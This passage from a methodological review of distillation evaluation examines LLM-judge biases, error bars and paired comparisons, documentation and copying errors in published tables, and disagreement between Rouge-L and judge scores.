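| 2 | Baseline, labelled B | Method, labelled A |
| 3 | Method, labelled B | Baseline, labelled A |
| 4 | Baseline, labelled A | Method, labelled B |

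Each output appears twice in each position and twice under each label. A judge that always chose the first output would give each student a win rate of 50%.

Swapping stops the order from favouring either student, but it can't restore the information that a biased verdict loses. Suppose the judge picks the first output regardless of content in a share b of comparisons, and otherwise prefers the new method in a share w. The measured win rate over both orders is

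0.5 × b + (1 − b) × w

With b at 40% and w at 80%, the result is 68%. Testing in only one order would have given 88% with the new method first, or 48% with it second. The balanced figure correctly shows that the new method is better but understates how often it is better. A paper should therefore report the share of pairs on which the verdict changed with the order. If that share is near one half, the judge is poorly suited to the comparison, whatever the average.

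### Length

A model judge may reward extra words that add nothing to an answer. Rating longer answers higher isn't necessarily wrong, since they often contain more useful content. To test for the problem, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained numbered lists. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information and put the rephrased items in front of the original ones. A judge failed the test if it considered the padded answer better. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 failed in 8.7%.

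GPT-4's result is reassuring about plain repetition but doesn't cover the more common kind of padding, in which a student adds plausible sentences that the user didn't ask for. The prompts of Gu and colleagues and Ko and colleagues encourage high ratings for such padding because both list level of detail as a factor to consider. For the question about who painted "Girl with a Pearl Earring", the reference "Vermeer" is complete but contains no detail. A student that adds the painter's dates and home town may get a higher rating than the reference, and if it gets the dates wrong, the judge needs enough knowledge to detect the error. Dhakal and colleagues' rubric discourages such padding by listing fluff as a fault.

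Distillation methods can change the length of a student's answers, as MiniLLM's uncorrected objective did, so this bias can favour one method over another. A tester can take several precautions:

- Replace "level of detail" in the prompt with "as much detail as the instruction calls for", and tell the judge that unnecessary length is a fault.
- Report each student's average answer length next to its judge score.
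- Repeat the comparison on only those items for which the two students' answers differ in length by less than, say, 20%. A lead that disappears there may come from length, although this smaller set may also contain easier questions.
- Pad 50 answers with sentences that restate what they already contain, and have the judge rate both versions. The average change in rating measures how much the judge rewards empty words.

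The last check is the most useful because it tests the judge and prompt the paper uses. The 2023 results come from models that few researchers would choose now.

### The judge's own style and its relatives

A model judge may give higher ratings to text that resembles its own. Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates that model and human judges gave the same chatbots. GPT-4's win rate was about 10 percentage points higher when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were, and Claude-v1's was about 25 points higher when it judged itself. GPT-3.5 showed no such effect. Zheng and colleagues considered their data too limited to establish a bias, since the higher ratings could also reflect something of value in the answers that people overlook.

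In distillation the judge is rarely one of the students, but a student can learn the judge's style from its training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) examines three relations between the judge and the model that generated this data: they are the same model, one is derived from the other, or they belong to the same family. Judges tended to favour students trained on data from such models. Hiding which student wrote an answer doesn't help, because the style is in the answer itself.

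If a GPT-4-family teacher wrote the training answers for three competing distillation methods, all three students pick up some of its style, and a judge from that family may favour them about equally. The SFT baseline, trained on answers written by people, gets no such advantage. The judge would then exaggerate the benefit of distillation as a whole while ranking the three methods correctly, which makes the bias easy to overlook.

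In the standard procedure, the teacher usually learns its answering style from Dolly, which people wrote, so this risk is small. Another risk is that Gu and colleagues use ChatGPT's answers as the VicunaEval references and GPT-4 as the judge, and both models come from OpenAI. If GPT-4 favours ChatGPT's style, the references get more points and every student's judge ratio falls. This may partly explain why their LLaMA teacher has a lower ratio on VicunaEval than on DollyEval.

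Fan and colleagues' main comparison avoids these relations because the teacher and students come from Google's T5 family and the judge is a Qwen model from Alibaba. They state that they carefully eliminated the judge's biases. The claim is reasonable for order and labels, but their four queries don't control for length or for a general preference for certain wording.

The best protection against bias toward related models is a judge from a different model family than the teacher, the student's base model, and the models that wrote the training data and references. When this is impossible, a second judge from a different developer can show whether the ranking depends on the choice of judge. Two judges that agree may still share a bias, since many developers train on similar data and some train on the outputs of each other's models.

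### Random variation in the ratings

Gu et al., Ko et al. and Dhakal et al. all set the judge's temperature to 0.7, so the same answer can get a 6 in one call and a 7 in the next. Averaging removes most of this noise. If repeated ratings of one answer have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over 80 VicunaEval questions has a standard deviation of about 0.06 points on the 10-point scale. With references rated 8, that is 0.7 points of judge ratio. Averaging over five sampled answers per question reduces it to about 0.3 points.

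A temperature of 0 makes the ratings more repeatable but not more accurate. If a judge gives a 6 and a 7 nearly equal probability, greedy decoding always outputs the slightly more likely number, and the rating doesn't show how close the two were. Averaging three ratings sampled at a moderate temperature can preserve that information. Wang and colleagues, in their paper on fair evaluation, recommend doing this and asking for the explanation before the rating. For a test with hundreds of items, one call at temperature 0 in each order is usually enough, and the money saved is better spent on more items.

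If a judge refuses to rate an answer, or writes its rating in a form that the scoring program can't read, the program should repeat the call. The paper should report how many items still have no rating. Leaving those items out is safe only if they are left out for every student, because a judge may fail most often on broken answers.

### How far judges agree with people

Papers most often rely on a result from Zheng and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other. On MT-Bench questions, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts in 85% of comparisons, and the experts agreed with each other in 81%. When ties counted as a third possible verdict, the rates for first-turn comparisons were 66% and 63%.

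This is good evidence for model judges in general, but it applies only partly to distilled students. The chatbots in that study ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, and many of the comparisons were between models of very different ability. Two students from one base model are much harder to tell apart. The 85% figure also comes from one judge with one prompt. Dhakal and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues to support using a strong model as judge, but their own judge is GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model. Fan and colleagues call their evaluation a surrogate for human evaluation and use a third model as judge, on tasks that aren't in MT-Bench.

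Gu and colleagues offer a more direct comparison, because they collected human verdicts on some of the same students. Volunteers compared answers to 50 SelfInst prompts without knowing which model had written them, and could choose either answer or call a tie. They preferred the 7-billion-parameter MiniLLM student to all three baselines and found it comparable to its teacher. GPT-4 also rated MiniLLM the best student on SelfInst, with a judge ratio of 73.1, compared with 69.2 to 71.5 for the baselines and 75.5 for the teacher. With so few models, this agreement could partly be luck, and the paper doesn't report how often GPT-4 and the volunteers agreed on individual answers.

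A judge's mistakes can have two quite different effects on a comparison. If it agrees with people at a rate a, and its errors favour neither student, a true win rate w becomes

a × w + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

If a judge's errors favour neither student, a student that people prefer 60% of the time would get a measured win rate of 56% with a judge that is right 80% of the time, and 53% with one that is right 65% of the time. The lead shrinks but the ranking stays correct, and using more items can compensate for the smaller lead. But a judge with an 80% agreement rate whose mistakes nearly all favour the longer answer can reverse the ranking, and more items will only make the wrong result look more certain. The agreement rate alone doesn't show whether the errors favour one student, so a human check should also record which student they favoured.

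Checking the judge against people takes little work. Two people each compare the same 100 pairs of answers without seeing which student model wrote which answer. If the judge agrees with one person on 75 of the 100 pairs, its true rate of agreement with that person is probably between about 66% and 83%. With only two choices, guessing would produce 50% agreement, so 75% is halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. The rate at which the two people agree with each other shows how much better a judge could reasonably do.

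### Judge versions

A name such as "GPT-4" can refer to several models, so it isn't enough to identify a judge. OpenAI released one fixed version of GPT-4 in March 2023 and another in June 2023, and several more followed under related names. Gu and colleagues first posted their paper in June 2023 and describe their judge only as "GPT-4". Anyone who now tries to reproduce their ratios has to guess which version to call, and the provider may no longer offer it.

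Newer papers use other judges, which makes scores even harder to compare across papers. Dhakal and colleagues name GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and Luong and colleagues name Claude Haiku 4.5. A stricter judge lowers every student's average, and dividing by the references' average corrects for this only if the judge lowers both averages by the same proportion. Scores from two judge versions therefore shouldn't share a column in a results table, even when the prompt is identical.

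A judge with public weights does not depend on a provider. Anyone with enough hardware can download Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge that Fan and colleagues used, and run the same comparison years later. But an older open model may be a weaker judge than the best commercial ones. One solution is to use a commercial model for the main result and also report scores from an open one, so that others can repeat the comparison later.

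If a provider withdraws the judge in the middle of a project, the tester has to rate every student with the replacement, including those that already have scores. This is possible only if the generated answers are still available. The old judge's ratings for about 100 answers also help, because rating those answers again shows how much of a change in scores comes from the judge.

### A documentation failure

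Luong and colleagues give two conflicting descriptions of their judge. According to the main text, Claude Haiku 4.5 received the instruction, input, reference and student's answer and rated quality from 0 to 10. In the appendix, they print an MT-Bench prompt with a scale of 1 to 10 and no place for a reference. There, they explain that the judge rated the student's answer and the reference in separate calls, and that the reported score is the ratio of the two ratings.

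The two descriptions can produce different scores for the same answer. An answer rated 4 beside a reference rated 8 scores 40 under the first description and 50 under the second. Only the judge in the first description could check facts against the reference. Anyone who wants to reproduce the table has to choose one of the two descriptions.

The published scores for SelfInst and UnNI appear to be average ratings multiplied by ten. An average of 100 whole-number ratings, multiplied by ten, is always a multiple of 0.1. Of the 20 scores, 15 are multiples of 0.1, such as 45.40 and 42.10, where chance would produce about two. The other five, 17.68, 15.56, 16.77, 19.39 and 11.52, all match an average of 99 whole-number ratings multiplied by ten. For example, 114 points over 99 ratings gives 11.52. Ratios to separately rated references would hardly ever produce this pattern, unless every reference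 had received a 10.

The scores are probably plain averages multiplied by ten, as the main text implies, from about 100 items per test set with an occasional missing rating. But the judge seems to have used the appendix's scale of 1 to 10. The lowest score in the table is 10.14, for one of the competing methods on VicunaEval, which on that scale would mean that nearly every answer got a 1. On a scale from 0 to 10, a student that bad should have received some zeros and could have scored below 10. It isn't possible to tell from the scores whether the judge saw the references.

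A score that close to the minimum is also a reason to check the answers themselves. Either the student produced almost nothing of value on 80 questions, or something went wrong in generation or scoring. Publishing the judge's raw output would show which, and would take up very little space.

### A recommended set-up

Pairwise comparison is the better main measurement for testing a new distillation method against its strongest competitor, because the judge compares the two students' answers directly. Single-answer ratings are a useful addition, since a win rate doesn't show whether both students are good or both are terrible.

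1. Choose a current, capable judge that is unrelated to the teacher, the student's base model and the source of the training data. Record the exact version and the dates of the calls.
2. Before looking at any results, test the judge on about 50 items. Submit each reference as if a student had written it, and then submit the reference of a different item. The first should get a rating near the top of the scale and the second one near the bottom. Run the padding test as well.
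3. Show the judge the instruction, the input and the reference, described as one possible answer that may contain errors. Name the criteria, include a sentence against needless length, and ask for a brief explanation before the verdict.
4. Compare the two students' answers in both orders, with the labels swapped in half of the items. Count a win only if both orders agree, count everything else as a tie, and report the share of ties.
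5. Rate every student, the teacher and the SFT baseline one answer at a time with the same judge. Report the average raw rating from 1 to 10. If a ratio is necessary for comparison with earlier work, rate each reference once and divide the totals.
6. Have two people compare 100 of the pairs, and report how often the judge agreed with them and which student its errors favoured.
7. Repeat the pairwise comparison with a second judge from another developer, preferably one with public weights.
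8. Publish the full prompts, the temperature, the formula, the number of missing ratings and the judge's complete output for every item.

DollyEval, SelfInst and VicunaEval together have 832 items. With one greedy answer per item from each student, judging a pair of students in both orders takes 1,664 calls. Using all five sampled answers takes 8,320. If that is too expensive, dropping four of the five samples loses less information than dropping items, because five answers to one question are more alike than answers to five questions. Both orders should be kept, since comparing two similar students in only one order may mostly measure which answer came first.

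## Deciding whether one student is better than another

Among the Llama 3.2 students of Luong and colleagues, the one trained with DRKL, their variant of reverse KL, scores 29.06 Rouge-L on DollyEval, and the runner-up scores 28.93. Repeating the experiment could easily reverse that order, because chance enters a score at several points:

| Source of chance | How to measure it | Does the usual "±" include it? |
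|---|---|---|
| Which prompts are in the test set | Spread of the scores across prompts | No |
| Which answers the student happens to sample | Generate again with new seeds | Yes |
| Which training run produced the student | Train again with a new training seed | No |
| Which rating the judge happens to give | Call the judge again | Only for judge scores, if each new answer gets its own call |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the first of these data noise and the second prediction noise.

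In the tables of Ko et al. and Luong et al., the number after each score is the standard deviation over five generation seeds, with the same trained student and the same prompts each time. For example, Ko et al. report a score of 23.33 on DollyEval for their smallest SFT baseline, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so a sixth seed would probably give a score within half a point of 23.33. The 0.22 doesn't measure how much the score would change with 500 other prompts or a second training run, and either can change it more than a new seed does.

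### How much the choice of prompts matters

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts in a test set as a random draw from a much larger imaginary collection of similar prompts. The score on the test set is then an estimate of the score on the whole collection. Its standard error, the typical size of the miss, is

SE = s / √n

where n is the number of prompts and s is the standard deviation of the scores across prompts. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. Papers rarely report s for Rouge-L, so the next table assumes a spread of 20 points, after averaging the five sampled answers to each prompt:

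| Test set | Prompts | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DollyEval | 500 | 0.9 | ±1.8 |
| SelfInst | 252 | 1.3 | ±2.5 |
| VicunaEval | 80 | 2.2 | ±4.4 |

Anyone with the per-prompt scores can replace the assumed spread of 20 with the actual one. The spread is probably lower for VicunaEval, where nearly all references are long and few answers score near 0 or 100. If it were 10, the standard error would be 1.1.

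Sampling more answers per prompt hardly reduces the uncertainty in a student's average score. A standard deviation of 0.3 between runs on 500 prompts, which is typical of Ko and colleagues' DollyEval results, implies that answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of about 7 points. Averaging five answers reduces this to about 3 points, which is small next to the spread of 20 between prompts. Treating the 2,500 answers as independent measurements would give a standard error of 0.4 instead of the correct 0.9, because the five answers to each prompt share that prompt's difficulty.

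Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to remove sampling noise. In one of his examples, a model answers true/false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Greedy decoding makes each answer either certainly right or certainly wrong. The variance between questions then rises from 1/12 to 1/4, and resampling cannot reduce it. A greedy run is still useful for measuring how the student behaves at that setting.

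S-NI needs a different calculation because its items come in groups that share an instruction. Miller compared the ordinary standard error with one that allows for such groups, on reading tests with several questions per passage. The grouped standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, which had 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but only 10% larger on RACE-H. To calculate it for S-NI, one subtracts the overall average from every score, adds up the results within each task, squares those sums, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by n. If each task had 41 items and scores within a task had a correlation of 0.1, the grouped standard error would be 2.2 times the ordinary one. The thousands of items in S-NI may therefore give only as much precision as several hundred independent items.

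### Comparing two students on the same prompts

Those standard errors make most published gaps look hopeless, but they apply to one student's score. When two students answer the same prompts, much of the error is common to both and cancels. Take two students and five prompts:

| Prompt | Student A | Student B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 78 | 2 |
| 2 | 30 | 29 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
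| 4 | 45 | 44 | 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| Average | 45 | 43 | 2 |

Each student's average has a standard error of 12, so the two averages alone could not separate them. But the differences have a standard deviation of only 1, so their average has a standard error of 1/√5, or about 0.4. A is reliably better on prompts like these. Miller gives a formula that connects the two calculations:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

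Here r is the correlation between the two students' scores across prompts, which is almost 1 in the example. It will be lower for real students, since they sample different wordings, but two students from the same base model usually score low on the same prompts. The next table uses the same assumed spread of 20. Its last column gives the smallest true gap that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors.

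| Test set | SE without pairing | SE with r = 0.5 | SE with r = 0.8 | Detectable gap with r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DollyEval | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| SelfInst | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| VicunaEval | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 4.0 |

Published gaps are typically between 0.3 and 1.5 points. On DollyEval, DRKL leads the next-best method by 0.08 points with Qwen3, 0.13 with Llama 3.2 and 0.86 with OPT. The first two leads are far too small to interpret, and the third is only about 1.5 standard errors if r is 0.8. On the same set, the smallest MiniLLM student leads the SFT baseline by 1.3 points. That is 2.3 standard errors if r is 0.8 but 1.5 if r is 0.5, so a reader can't tell whether the lead exceeds chance without the per-prompt scores.

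Larger test sets distinguish students more reliably. With OPT, DRKL leads by 3.0 points on UnNI. If 3,000 UnNI items have long references, the standard error of a difference is about 0.2, so the choice of prompts cannot explain the lead. To detect a true gap of 1 point 80% of the time, a tester needs about 1,260 prompts, more than the 832 in DollyEval, SelfInst and VicunaEval combined. Detecting a gap of half a point as often takes about 5,000.

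Pairing requires no extra scoring, since the scoring program already produces a score for each answer. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports that pairing can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can. Researchers only have to keep and publish the score for each answer.

### A published interval that is hard to interpret

Luong and colleagues deserve credit for including a paired analysis, which few distillation papers do. They compared DRKL with reverse KL on the Llama 3.2 pair and report an average gain of 0.43 over the five test sets, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.49. They do not say what they resampled or which scores they paired, so the meaning of the interval is unclear.

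The interval's width implies a standard error of about 0.03. If each student's scores have a spread of 20 and the two students' scores correlate at 0.8, the choice of prompts alone would give the difference in their five-set averages a standard error of about 0.35 (assuming 3,000 items each for S-NI and UnNI, and ignoring the groups in S-NI). Halving the spread on VicunaEval would only lower this to 0.25. The two students would need nearly identical scores on every prompt to reach 0.03, so the interval almost certainly leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

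Luong and colleagues most likely compared the two students' five-set averages seed by seed. Even then, the interval is surprisingly narrow. If the two students' sampling errors are independent, the deviations in the results table suggest a standard error of about 0.12 for the gain, and so an interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.7. Five differences can fall close together by luck, and an interval built from only five values is unreliable anyway. It can support the claim that new samples from these two trained students, on these prompts, would probably show DRKL ahead again. It provides little evidence about new prompts and none about retraining, for which the paper lists no seeds.

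The paper has better evidence for DRKL elsewhere. In all five teacher–student pairs, including two GPT-2 pairs, DRKL has a higher five-set average than any of the nine other objectives. A single lucky training run could not produce that. The pairs share their prompts, so they are not fully independent tests, but a consistent result over five sets of training runs is more persuasive than a tight interval around the result from one set.

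### Averages over the five sets

The 0.43 also shows what a five-set average can conceal. These are its parts:

| Test set | DRKL minus reverse KL (Llama 3.2) |
|---|---|
| DollyEval | +0.54 |
| SelfInst | +0.96 |
| VicunaEval | +0.81 |
| S-NI | −0.25 |
| UnNI | +0.08 |

SelfInst and VicunaEval account for 83% of the gain but have only 332 prompts between them. The students score about the same on S-NI and UnNI, which have thousands of items. Weighting every test set equally gives one VicunaEval question as much influence as about six from DollyEval, or nearly 40 from a set of 3,000. If S-NI and UnNI each had 3,000 items and every prompt counted equally, the average gain would be 0.01.

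Weighting every prompt equally isn't obviously right either, because UnNI's machine-written questions would then far outweigh the practical tasks in SelfInst. This weighting and equal weight for every test set are both arbitrary, and a gain that appears under only one of them is fragile. Under the assumptions above, VicunaEval contributes about two thirds of the error variance when the test sets are weighted equally, and leaving it out reduces the standard error from 0.35 to 0.26. The average of the other four sets is therefore more precise, and it also avoids Rouge-L comparisons with ChatGPT's wording.

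Counting the sets that a method wins can mislead, because some wins may be due to chance. In a hypothetical example from Miller, one model leads on two benchmarks out of three, but both leads are within the range of chance. The other model leads on the third, which has 5,000 questions, and that lead is statistically significant. A results table should therefore give the difference and its standard error for each set, with any average as an extra.

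### Picking the best of many

If ten methods are equally good, one will still score highest by chance. If each five-set average has a standard error of 0.25, counting only the error that does not cancel when students share prompts, the highest average will typically be about 0.4 points above the methods' common true score. That is as large as DRKL's leads with Qwen3 and Llama 3.2.

This matters most when researchers try many versions of their own method and report the winner. Ko and colleagues' DISTILLM stores student-generated answers in a buffer and reuses them in training. They tried five buffer sizes and settled on 1,000, and the scores they publish for that comparison are from the five test sets:

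| Buffer size | Average Rouge-L over the five sets |
|---|---|
| 250 | 21.0 |
| 500 | 21.6 |
| 1,000 (chosen) | 22.9 |
| 2,000 | 22.4 |
| 4,000 | 21.7 |

GKD, DISTILLM's strongest competitor in the main comparison, averages 21.4. DISTILLM leads it by 1.5 points with the chosen buffer size of 1,000 and by 0.2 with a buffer of 500, and trails it with a buffer of 250. Perhaps 1,000 is the best size, but the score for each size comes from a separate training run. If the team chose the size by these scores, part of the 1.5-point lead is luck that would not recur on new prompts.

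Choosing settings on validation examples and running the test sets once avoids picking a version that scored well on the test sets by chance. If someone has already compared ten versions on the test sets, a simple correction is to widen the interval from 1.96 to 2.8 standard errors on each side. Reporting all ten scores also lets readers judge how much the best version stands out.

### Why a score does not carry over to another paper

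Both Ko and colleagues and Gu and colleagues trained a 120-million-parameter GPT-2 student with MiniLLM and compared it with an SFT baseline. Their judge ratios are:

| Test set | Gu and colleagues: SFT → MiniLLM | Ko and colleagues: SFT → MiniLLM |
|---|---|---|
| DollyEval | 38.6 → 44.7 (+6.1) | 30.26 → 29.27 (−0.99) |
| SelfInst | 26.3 → 29.2 (+2.9) | 18.75 → 20.76 (+2.01) |
| VicunaEval | 32.8 → 34.1 (+1.3) | 18.43 → 20.82 (+2.39) |

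The order reverses on DollyEval. Ko and colleagues' ratios are also lower throughout, as their teacher's were, so the scores themselves can't be compared across the two papers.

Gu and colleagues found a clear advantage for MiniLLM on DollyEval and Ko and colleagues found no clear advantage, so the disagreement is real but narrower than the flip suggests. Suppose the ratings vary by 2 points from prompt to prompt, the references average 8, and r is 0.5. The difference between two judge ratios on 500 prompts then has a standard error of about 1.1. Gu and colleagues' +6.1 is over five standard errors from zero, while Ko and colleagues' −0.99 is consistent with no difference. The two gaps are 7.1 points apart, so the choice of prompts alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

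The two teams used different judge prompts (joint in the original, single-answer in the re-run), Dolly splits and GPUs. Only Ko and colleagues report adding pretraining text to the SFT baseline's training. For that baseline, the original team tried batch sizes of 32 and 64, while the re-run team tried 8, 16 and 32. Each team trained its own teacher, and the version of GPT-4 may have changed. Any of these differences could have contributed, as could ordinary variation between training runs, and we can't tell which did from the published numbers.

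A small experiment could narrow down the cause. Someone could generate answers to the DollyEval items with the models that Gu and colleagues released, then have the same judge rate those answers with each of the two prompts. If MiniLLM's lead disappears under the single-answer prompt, the judge prompt is the main cause. If the lead stays near 6 points, the cause lies in the training or the items.

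### Re-running the baselines

In most papers, researchers now retrain every baseline in their own set-up, which removes differences in data and scoring. But they may run a competitor's method less well than its inventors did.

One case shows how much can depend on it. Ko and colleagues introduced a variant of reverse KL called SRKL, which compares the student with a mixture of the teacher's and student's probabilities. Luong and colleagues later used it as a baseline for DRKL. Both teams distilled GPT-2 1.5B into the 120-million-parameter GPT-2:

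| | DollyEval | SelfInst | VicunaEval | S-NI | UnNI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRKL, Ko and colleagues | 25.21 | 12.98 | 15.77 | 25.83 | 28.62 | 21.68 |
| SRKL, Luong and colleagues | 24.48 | 10.69 | 14.96 | 23.25 | 24.01 | 19.48 |
| DRKL, Luong and colleagues | 25.51 | 12.34 | 16.33 | 23.39 | 26.57 | 20.83 |

DRKL scores 1.35 points above the re-run of SRKL but 0.85 below SRKL's original scores. The teachers' scores differ by at most 1.3 points on any test set, so differences in the test items are unlikely to explain SRKL's 4.6-point drop on UnNI. One possible cause is the pretraining text that Ko and colleagues added. If so, the re-run is the fairer comparison, provided that DRKL also trained without that text. If SRKL instead needed different settings, the re-run understates its performance.

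Ko and colleagues handled this risk partly by running MiniLLM's original code, though they re-implemented the other baselines. It is good practice to reproduce a baseline's published score in its original set-up before moving the baseline to the new one. A paper should also print the published score next to the new one, so that readers can notice a drop of several points and look for the reason.

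### Checking tables for copying errors

Some surprising results are clerical errors. In Ko and colleagues' results for the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT student, MiniLLM and ImitKD (which uses forward KL on student-generated text) both score 22.86 with a deviation of 0.28 on S-NI, and 27.33 with a deviation of 0.16 on UnNI. The chance of two separately trained students matching on all four numbers is less than one in a million, so someone probably pasted one method's results into the other's row.

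MiniLLM's row for the largest OPT student is more likely to be wrong than ImitKD's. MiniLLM beats the SFT baseline on S-NI by about 3 points with the two smaller OPT students but trails it by 2.1 with the largest, whereas ImitKD falls below the baseline at two of the three sizes. Until the team has checked MiniLLM's row, it isn't reliable evidence that MiniLLM fails on larger OPT students.

The same paper repeats other results. GKD scores 26.05 with a deviation of 0.23 on S-NI for two sizes of GPT-2, and two versions of the method trained with different divergences have the same SelfInst and VicunaEval scores. Luong and colleagues report the same ten numbers for the DKD baseline in a table of ordinary distillation and a table of on-policy distillation. They may have reused the old results deliberately, but they present them as on-policy in the second table.

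A short script can catch such errors by listing every score and deviation pair that appears more than once. It can also recompute the averages and differences quoted in the text. It takes minutes, and a reader can run it on a published table without the underlying data.

### A decision rule

The following rule is for claims that a new method beats its strongest competitor. It covers every source of chance in the first table and takes a modest amount of work.

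1. Before testing, name the competitor, the main test sets and the smallest gap worth having. A quarter of the distance between the SFT baseline and the teacher is a reasonable choice, or about 1.1 Rouge-L points on DollyEval for the smallest GPT-2.
2. Train each method at least three times with different training seeds, in one set-up and with equal tuning. Choose all settings on validation examples.
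3. For every prompt, average the scores over the sampled answers and the training runs, and subtract one method's average from the other's. Compute the average difference and its 95% interval, grouping S-NI by task. Do the same with the judge's ratings.
4. Check the training runs separately. If the methods were equally good, all three runs of the new one would beat all three of the other only one time in 20. With four runs each, it would be one time in 70. For a GPT-2 student that needs 3 GPU-hours per run, eight runs cost about 24 GPU-hours.
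5. Call the difference real if the interval excludes zero on the main sets and every run of the new method beats every run of the competitor. Call it worthwhile only if the whole interval lies above the smallest gap chosen in step 1.
6. Otherwise, report that the test found no clear difference, and print the interval. An interval from −0.2 to 0.3 rules out any gain worth having, while one from −0.5 to 2.5 means that the test was too small to decide.

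## When Rouge-L and the judge disagree

A new method can beat its competitor on Rouge-L and lose to it on the judge's score. Before deciding which score to believe, it helps to know how often the two disagree and by how much. Rank correlation measures how often they disagree, but it can make a trivial disagreement look serious.

### Comparing two rankings

Ko and colleagues report both scores for seven ways of training the 120-million-parameter GPT-2. Two of them, GKD and ImitKD, train partly or wholly on text that the student has generated. These are the DollyEval results:

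| Method | Rouge-L | Rank | Judge ratio | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISTILLM | 26.11 | 1 | 31.97 | 1 | 0 |
| MiniLLM | 23.84 | 2 | 29.27 | 6 | 16 |
| GKD | 23.75 | 3 | 29.75 | 5 | 4 |
| Word-level distillation | 23.52 | 4 | 30.33 | 2 | 4 |
| SeqKD | 23.38 | 5 | 30.11 | 4 | 1 |
| SFT baseline | 23.33 | 6 | 30.26 | 3 | 9 |
| ImitKD | 21.63 | 7 | 27.91 | 7 | 0 |

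The squared differences add up to 34. With n methods, Spearman's rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 34 / (7 × 48) = 0.39

The scale runs from −1 to 1, as it does for Kendall's correlation. The same calculation gives 0.82 on SelfInst and 0.75 on VicunaEval.

The correlation of 0.39 is weak evidence that the two scores barely agree on DollyEval. Both put DISTILLM first and ImitKD last, each by a wider margin than separates the five methods in between. Those five lie within 0.51 points of Rouge-L and 1.06 points of judge ratio, about the spread that the choice of prompts could produce by chance. If the five are really tied, their order under each score is random, and the correlation over all seven methods would average 0.64 and be 0.39 or lower about 12% of the time.

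MiniLLM's drop from second place to sixth is therefore fairly easy to explain. It leads word-level distillation by 0.32 Rouge-L points and trails it by 1.06 judge-ratio points, and neither gap is distinguishable from zero.

Ko and colleagues report both Rouge-L and judge scores for seven student models from three families, each on three test sets. In these 21 cases, the rank correlation between the two scores across methods ranges from 0.29 to 0.93, with a median of 0.79. In the three cases where it is below 0.4, most of the methods nearly tie on at least one of the scores. DISTILLM ranks first by both scores in 15 cases, and first by one and second by the other in the other six. So the two scores mostly agree about a method that is clearly ahead, but disagree about the order of the rest.

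Rouge-L and the judge appear to agree even more closely in the table that Zhang and colleagues published in 2026, but the table adds little independent evidence because it may rest partly on older scores. It covers eight methods for each of three student models, and the nine correlations range from 0.63 to 0.98. Both scores rank the team's own method first and MiniLLM second every time. For the largest MiniLLM student, however, some of the Rouge-L scores are identical to those from 2023, and the judge ratios are within 0.4 points of the 2023 ones on all three test sets.

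### Equal overlap, very different ratings

Luong and colleagues used newer models, with Qwen3 32B as the teacher, Qwen3 4B as the student and Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. Over their ten training objectives, the rank correlation is 0.77 on both SelfInst and VicunaEval and 0.67 on UnNI. These values are close to the median for Ko and colleagues, but the gaps in the underlying scores are much larger. The table shows four of the ten objectives, with Rouge-L first and the judge's score second in each cell. Sym-KL is the average of forward and reverse KL, and AB is a divergence with two adjustable parameters.

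| Objective | SelfInst | VicunaEval | UnNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRKL | 22.30 / 45.40 | 18.45 / 37.00 | 33.04 / 42.10 |
| Reverse KL | 21.33 / 42.10 | 18.82 / 36.50 | 32.51 / 11.30 |
| AB | 20.98 / 40.20 | 17.77 / 34.25 | 32.75 / 14.40 |
| Sym-KL | 21.06 / 17.68 | 18.29 / 33.00 | 32.68 / 39.80 |

On UnNI, AB and Sym-KL differ by only 0.07 Rouge-L points, but their judge scores are 14.4 and 39.8. Either Rouge-L missed a very large difference in quality or something went wrong with the judge's scores.

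Rouge-L can miss a lot on a single item. One UnNI item gives the strings "waterbottle" and "erbottlewat" and asks whether the second is a rotation of the first. It is, because moving "wat" from the front of the first string to the back produces the second. The reference is "Yes, the second string is a rotation of the first." The scores below come from applying the Rouge-L formula to the answers that Luong and colleagues print and to two invented answers at the bottom.

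| Source of the answer | Answer | Verdict | Rouge-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRKL | The reference plus the word "string" | Right | 95.2 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | "Yes", then a garbled explanation | Right | 42.6 |
| AB | Ends by saying that two misspelt strings "are not a rotation" | Wrong | 31.8 |
| Forward KL | "Yes, but", then a muddled procedure | Right | 30.0 |
| Sym-KL | Remarks on ways to check for rotations | None | 23.5 |
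| Invented | "No, the second string is not a rotation of the first." | Wrong | 85.7 |
| Invented | "Yes" | Right | 18.2 |

The invented wrong answer shares nine of the reference's ten words and scores more than four times as high as the bare "Yes". Among the students' own answers, AB's denial scores slightly higher than forward KL's "Yes".

Luong and colleagues use the item to show that several students describe a procedure without ever answering the question. This is a real failure that Rouge-L cannot detect directly, but it takes careful reading to tell whether a response answers the question. Luong and colleagues count the student trained with SFKL, a variant of forward KL, among those that never answer, although its first sentence says that the strings can be considered rotations of each other.

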